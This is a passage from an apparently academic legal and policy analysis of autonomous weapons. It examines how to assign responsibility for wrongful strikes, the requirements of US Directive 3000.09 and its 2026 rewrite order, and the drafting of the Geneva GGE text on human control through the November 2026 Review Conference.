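Outsiders benefit from good records only if they can see them. Article 90 of the Protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission needs consent for each investigation unless the states involved have accepted its competence. It may not publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to. The state that launched the munition will usually hold the logs, so it could keep them secret or claim that they were lost. States could reduce this problem by storing a sealed copy with an independent body, though few armed forces would willingly hand over details of their sensors during a war.

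### Keeping the blame from falling on the operator

A log can record to the millisecond when an operator pressed "approve", but it is much less likely to record that an official cut the test programme at a meeting five years earlier. Investigators who start from the log will therefore find the operator's mistake first. Similarly, the reprimand proposed after the second Patriot shoot-down would have gone to an officer, not to the people who chose the automatic mode and the training.

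Scharf and Bazzy would hold developers and procurement officers responsible as de facto commanders. They are right that software that filters targets moves discretion to the people who set its thresholds and choose its training data. But a programmer has no power to discipline soldiers or withdraw them from a battle, so calling the programmer a commander stretches effective control very far.

A more practical approach would be for the force to assign each task, in writing, to one named post before fielding the munition. A test director would answer for the error rates, a release officer for approving the software version, a planner for the traffic estimate, the commander for the area and any suspension, and the operator for reviewing pictures when there is enough time. If tests show that a review takes six seconds and the operator had four, whoever approved that timing or assigned too many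 munitions to one person is responsible for the failure. The records would have to cover those earlier decisions, including any decision to waive a test.

Akkus considers proposals to split responsibility among several people impracticable, and there is a real danger that everyone will blame someone else. Allocating duties avoids part of this problem because it establishes what each person had to do, so disciplinary or criminal law can deal with each failure separately instead of dividing one crime into shares. Commanders would still have to check the work of others. According to Scharf and Bazzy, the duty to seek information already prevents commanders from relying unreasonably on subordinates' assurances, so a planner's signature on a traffic estimate would not protect a commander who could see from the drone pictures that the road was full.

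Examiners can check whether the allocation works by giving half the staged strikes a cause outside the control room, such as a release officer who approved an untested update. They then count how often the investigators blame the operator in those cases.

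## What states have written into national policy and the Geneva text

A force has to keep mission logs or name a release officer only if its government or a treaty requires it. Some governments have written such rules for their own forces, and states have spent three years in Geneva drafting a common text. The American rules are the most detailed of those discussed here.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

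The loitering munition in the invented case would count as autonomous under the directive because its crew has selected only a type of vehicle. Operators of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is not a specific group.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so a tester could not fail a weapon on this clause alone.

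People often misread the clause. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The revision did not change this, and its text expressly covers weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

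**Verification and testing.** The directive requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test without jamming or decoys would fall short. Testers can count each "unintended engagement", the directive's term for force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. But the directive sets no number of trials and no maximum rate of such engagements. Developers must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the directive says does not mean the lowest possible level.

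Officials have to supply the missing figures. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that does not use AI. For the parts that do, the under secretary works with the department's chief AI officer to turn the department's ethical principles for AI into testable requirements. The directive therefore largely delegates the writing of requirements. That is reasonable, because a ship's gun and a loitering munition need different figures, but outsiders can't tell how strict the figures are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

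The directive is unusually precise about software changes. Testers must check that an update has not degraded critical safety features and look for new operating states. They must also consider the *state transition matrix*, which lists the ways a weapon can move from one state to another. The loitering munition, for example, might go from searching to tracking, then to diving. If an update let it go straight from searching to diving, the Pentagon's test director could order new operational tests of the whole system. Before fielding, developers must also demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon with "sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour, though the directive sets no specific time limit.

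**Time, area and ending an engagement.** The directive's clause on time and area is the closest to a complete requirement. A weapon must finish its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The mission order supplies the figures, such as two hours and a 10 km square. With the link jammed, the munition could not get operator input and would have to end the engagement, which testers can check on a range. But the directive sets no upper limit on either figure, so this clause would allow a week-long search over a city if the commander intended one, and another rule would have to prevent it.

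The requirements for human intervention are looser. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Patriot battery that fired when an officer ordered its launchers to "ready" might have failed the second requirement. A clear procedure can still be too slow, and only weapons classed as "operator-supervised" must let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to belong to that class. One of the ethical principles requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behaviour, but it doesn't specify who does so or how quickly, so an automatic abort might be enough.

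**Senior review.** An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that testing was realistic, that operators understand the controls and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

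Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment. A Phalanx defending its own ship would normally qualify, but the loitering munition, which searches for vehicles, would not. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate section on testing still applies under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check whether the tests were good enough.

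### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. No new version had appeared publicly by early December.

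The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, which a tester can measure once somebody has specified the conditions. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but sets no time limit for that action. A unit that grounded its munitions the day after a wrong strike could claim to meet this definition, even if nobody could have stopped the strike.

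Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault in the munition's software therefore could not remotely lock the weapon without that approval. The clause protects the chain of command from outside interference, and it makes the military's own fault reporting more important.

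The memorandum also orders officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate". Those methods may matter more to engineers than a new definition of human judgement would.

Writers also disagree about which systems the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system, which could bring targeting software under the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors an update over a rewrite.

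Congress may settle part of the matter itself. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would write the senior review into law, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports. It would also require systems to:

- allow human supervision and have a means of intervening or ending an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
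- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These provisions go further than the directive, which does not require supervision of every autonomous weapon. But the bill repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, and the House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the bill would pass Congress. The office that would confirm that testing was realistic also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and a stricter rule would have little effect without money to run the trials.

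Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would change the policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. A military that wants reliable weapons has good reason to test them, since a munition that mistakenly hits lorries wastes warheads, but it has much less reason to pay for an operator who can call off a strike on a correctly identified vehicle because a bus has stopped beside it.

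The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. A new command for autonomous warfare is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's planners will need the revised directive well before then.

### Britain, Australia and other states

Britain's main policy on military AI is the Defence Ministry's JSP 936. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of several countries' wording on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers instead to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The two phrases could lead to different judgments of the same weapon, because an operator who watches a munition dive but has no working abort command is overseeing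 it, in the ordinary sense of the word, but not controlling it. Neither phrase specifies how many seconds the operator needs.

NATO's principles for using AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in Geneva calling for "meaningful human control". Australia did not join the statement, and The Cove describes its position as permissive in form. In the Geneva talks, however, Australia has argued for fairly technical wording on testing.

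At a meeting in September 2026, Russia repeated its view that each state should choose its own forms of control. China said it supports the continuous development of rules for new technologies within the convention, but did not propose any particular requirement. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks.

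Of these policies, only the American directive combines a general standard with named officials, required tests and conditions for approval. The British, NATO and joint-statement phrases are principles, and Russia's list of control methods, described earlier, lets each state choose which to use. A principle can still be useful, because someone may later have to explain how a weapon meets it, but two forces could adopt the same principle and build very different controls.

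### The Geneva text up to July 2026

The Geneva talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the parties asked the group to agree, by consensus, on "elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

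A version from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, that prohibition was gone. The text stated instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and listed five measures that states "should" take:

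- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction.
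- Limit operation to a defined perimeter and use to "military objects".

The second measure lists four quantities that an engineer could cap but gives no figures. The "and/or" in the fourth makes it weaker than it looks. A munition set to destroy itself after two hours would satisfy it, even if nobody could recall the munition to stop it hitting a bus in the first ten minutes.

The term "military objects" in the fifth measure is ambiguous. The law already restricts attacks to military objectives, so the measure adds nothing if the two terms mean the same thing. The ICRC reads "military objects" as covering only objects that are military by nature, which would add a new limit.

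The December text and the American directive overlap a good deal:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed |
| Time and area | Weapon keeps to the commander's intentions, or stops or asks | States should limit both, along with target types and engagements |
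| Stopping | Clear procedures for deactivation; power to end an engagement in time only for operator-supervised weapons | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction, or both |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy using countermeasures | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations |
| Modifications | Retesting, and a new senior review if the change is substantial | Legal review if the change significantly affects targeting or effects |
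| Approval | Named senior officials, twice | Legal review, with no named reviewer |

On most of these subjects, the American policy sets stricter requirements for its own forces than the Geneva text would have set for all states. The exception is limits on area and time, which the Geneva text directs states to impose, while the American directive requires only that the weapon stay within whatever limits the commander chooses.

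*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at a consultation in January 2026 objected that legal reviews, testing and training appeared as recommendations when they should be obligations. Some also worried that the word "significantly" in the third measure would let a weapon make small changes to its own mission. If the invented munition moved its boundary by 200 metres, the change might look small on a map but still bring a village within reach.

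Under an earlier draft, states would have had to ensure that effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Under the December text, they would only have to ensure that those people can adequately anticipate and control the effects. The chair said he changed that part of the text to streamline it and avoid duplication. Human Rights Watch wanted the four adjectives restored because it considers those qualities essential to meaningful control.

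"Anticipate" covers much of what "predictable" did, and examiners could test either with the forecasting trials described earlier. The measure has no real substitute for the other three words. Without "reliable", nothing in it implies a need for a failure rate, and without "traceable", nothing implies a need for the logs investigators would use.

The draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026 restored all four qualities. According to the ICRC, they now applied to the operation and functioning of the weapon, and the draft required its identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Engineers can test a weapon's functions more easily than its effects, but this requirement is also weaker, because it covers predictability only in the narrow sense described earlier.

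The same draft dropped the restriction to military objects but kept four measures on human judgement and control. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored and a ban on targeting people added, but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

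### What the group struck out in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair issued a revised draft on 3 September, one day before the group had to finish.

Delegates' statements partly show what was in dispute. According to a United Nations transcript, the Philippines regretted the deletion of the previous paragraph 34 but understood the reason. Paragraph 34 was one of the prohibitions in the July draft. If that draft kept the order of the December text, the paragraph barred states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Observers had disliked its exception for training and countermeasures, which the chair had borrowed from the Convention on Cluster Munitions without that treaty's reporting duties.

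In another United Nations transcript, Australia asked the group to restore "realistic" before "simulations", because realistic simulations give users confidence in the weapon and inform the judgement they need to use it lawfully. Without that word, a simulation of three lorries on a straight road in good weather could satisfy the text, and a munition that passed it could fail in traffic.

Delegations also disputed the four adjectives again. Australia acknowledged that a number of delegations wanted "predictable" and "explainable", but pointed out that the terms are difficult to use because they have separate technical meanings. For example, engineers may be able to predict how often a neural network will err without being able to explain any single error. But drafters could solve this by defining each term, whereas deleting the terms leaves testers with less to work from.

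The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it a few days later and called the agreed elements "a monumental result". In his summary, the measures for the weapon's life cycle are based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. He did not mention predictability or reliability. Understanding alone is a weaker standard, since a person can understand that a weapon is unpredictable.

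The phrase on the human role seems to have changed as well. Both the chair and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment" in the final report, wording in which "human" no longer modifies "control". That would suit the United States, which had rejected the term "human control" in March. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control, but a state that took the opposite view could have accepted the same words.

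Accounts of the session differ mainly on whom to blame. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the report "heavily watered-down", describes the United States and Russia as chipping away at the text, and links to a *Washington Post* article. The chair named nobody and stressed that every delegation had made difficult concessions. Austria also named nobody, but complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Since Austria had joined the consensus and wanted to build on the report, its complaint is good evidence that the late cuts were substantial. The evidence that the United States and Russia were responsible comes from the press, but it fits the objections both governments had made in public for months.

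Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The report itself was more cautious, recommending that the parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

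The states that wanted a treaty made their case at the convention's Review Conference, a five-day meeting that ran over into the morning of 21 November. Austria had argued in September that more discussion would not settle the open points, and that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches". Russia had said before the conference that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus.

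A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold describes how the wording changed as the week went on:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
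| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

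The conference adopted the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This wording leaves open whether states are writing a treaty, which "negotiate" would have implied, and whether the instrument must forbid something, which "prohibitions and restrictions" would have settled. Løvold reports no deadline for completing it. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

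The consensus rule gives every party a veto. That favours states content with existing law, because they lose nothing if the talks fail. States that want binding limits could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines, but probably without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

The outcome is less damaging to the third view, which breaks legal duties into testable parts. Friday's "framework protocol" would have codified existing law and set out measures to strengthen its implementation. States could do much of that in a non-binding document, for instance by agreeing on how to test abort commands. But a voluntary test method helps only where a government uses it and publishes enough of the results for others to check.

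### Whether these texts show what the law requires

The US directive is poor evidence that the law already requires states to test their weapons in realistic conditions and make them stop at set limits. It is a department's policy, which the department can waive in part or rewrite, and it lists compliance with the law of war as a separate duty. A government may also test its weapons because it wants them to work, and practice followed for that reason does not create customary law.

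The practice is also little help in interpreting Article 57. Lawyers can use the way parties apply a treaty as evidence of what they agreed it means, but the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

The Geneva report is better evidence of shared opinion because so many states accepted it by consensus, but its weight varies by paragraph. Paragraphs that restate existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians, confirm duties that already bind states. For the measures on control, the mandate left open what kind of instrument would result, and Türkiye's statement shows that at least one government accepted the wording on the understanding that it created no new duty.

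National practice is more useful as evidence of what is feasible. A government that requires its weapons to end any engagement that exceeds set limits of time and area can hardly claim that such a mechanism is impracticable for its own forces. The argument is weaker against a poorer force that cannot obtain the technology. It also doesn't show that a weapon's limits were suitable for a particular place and time.
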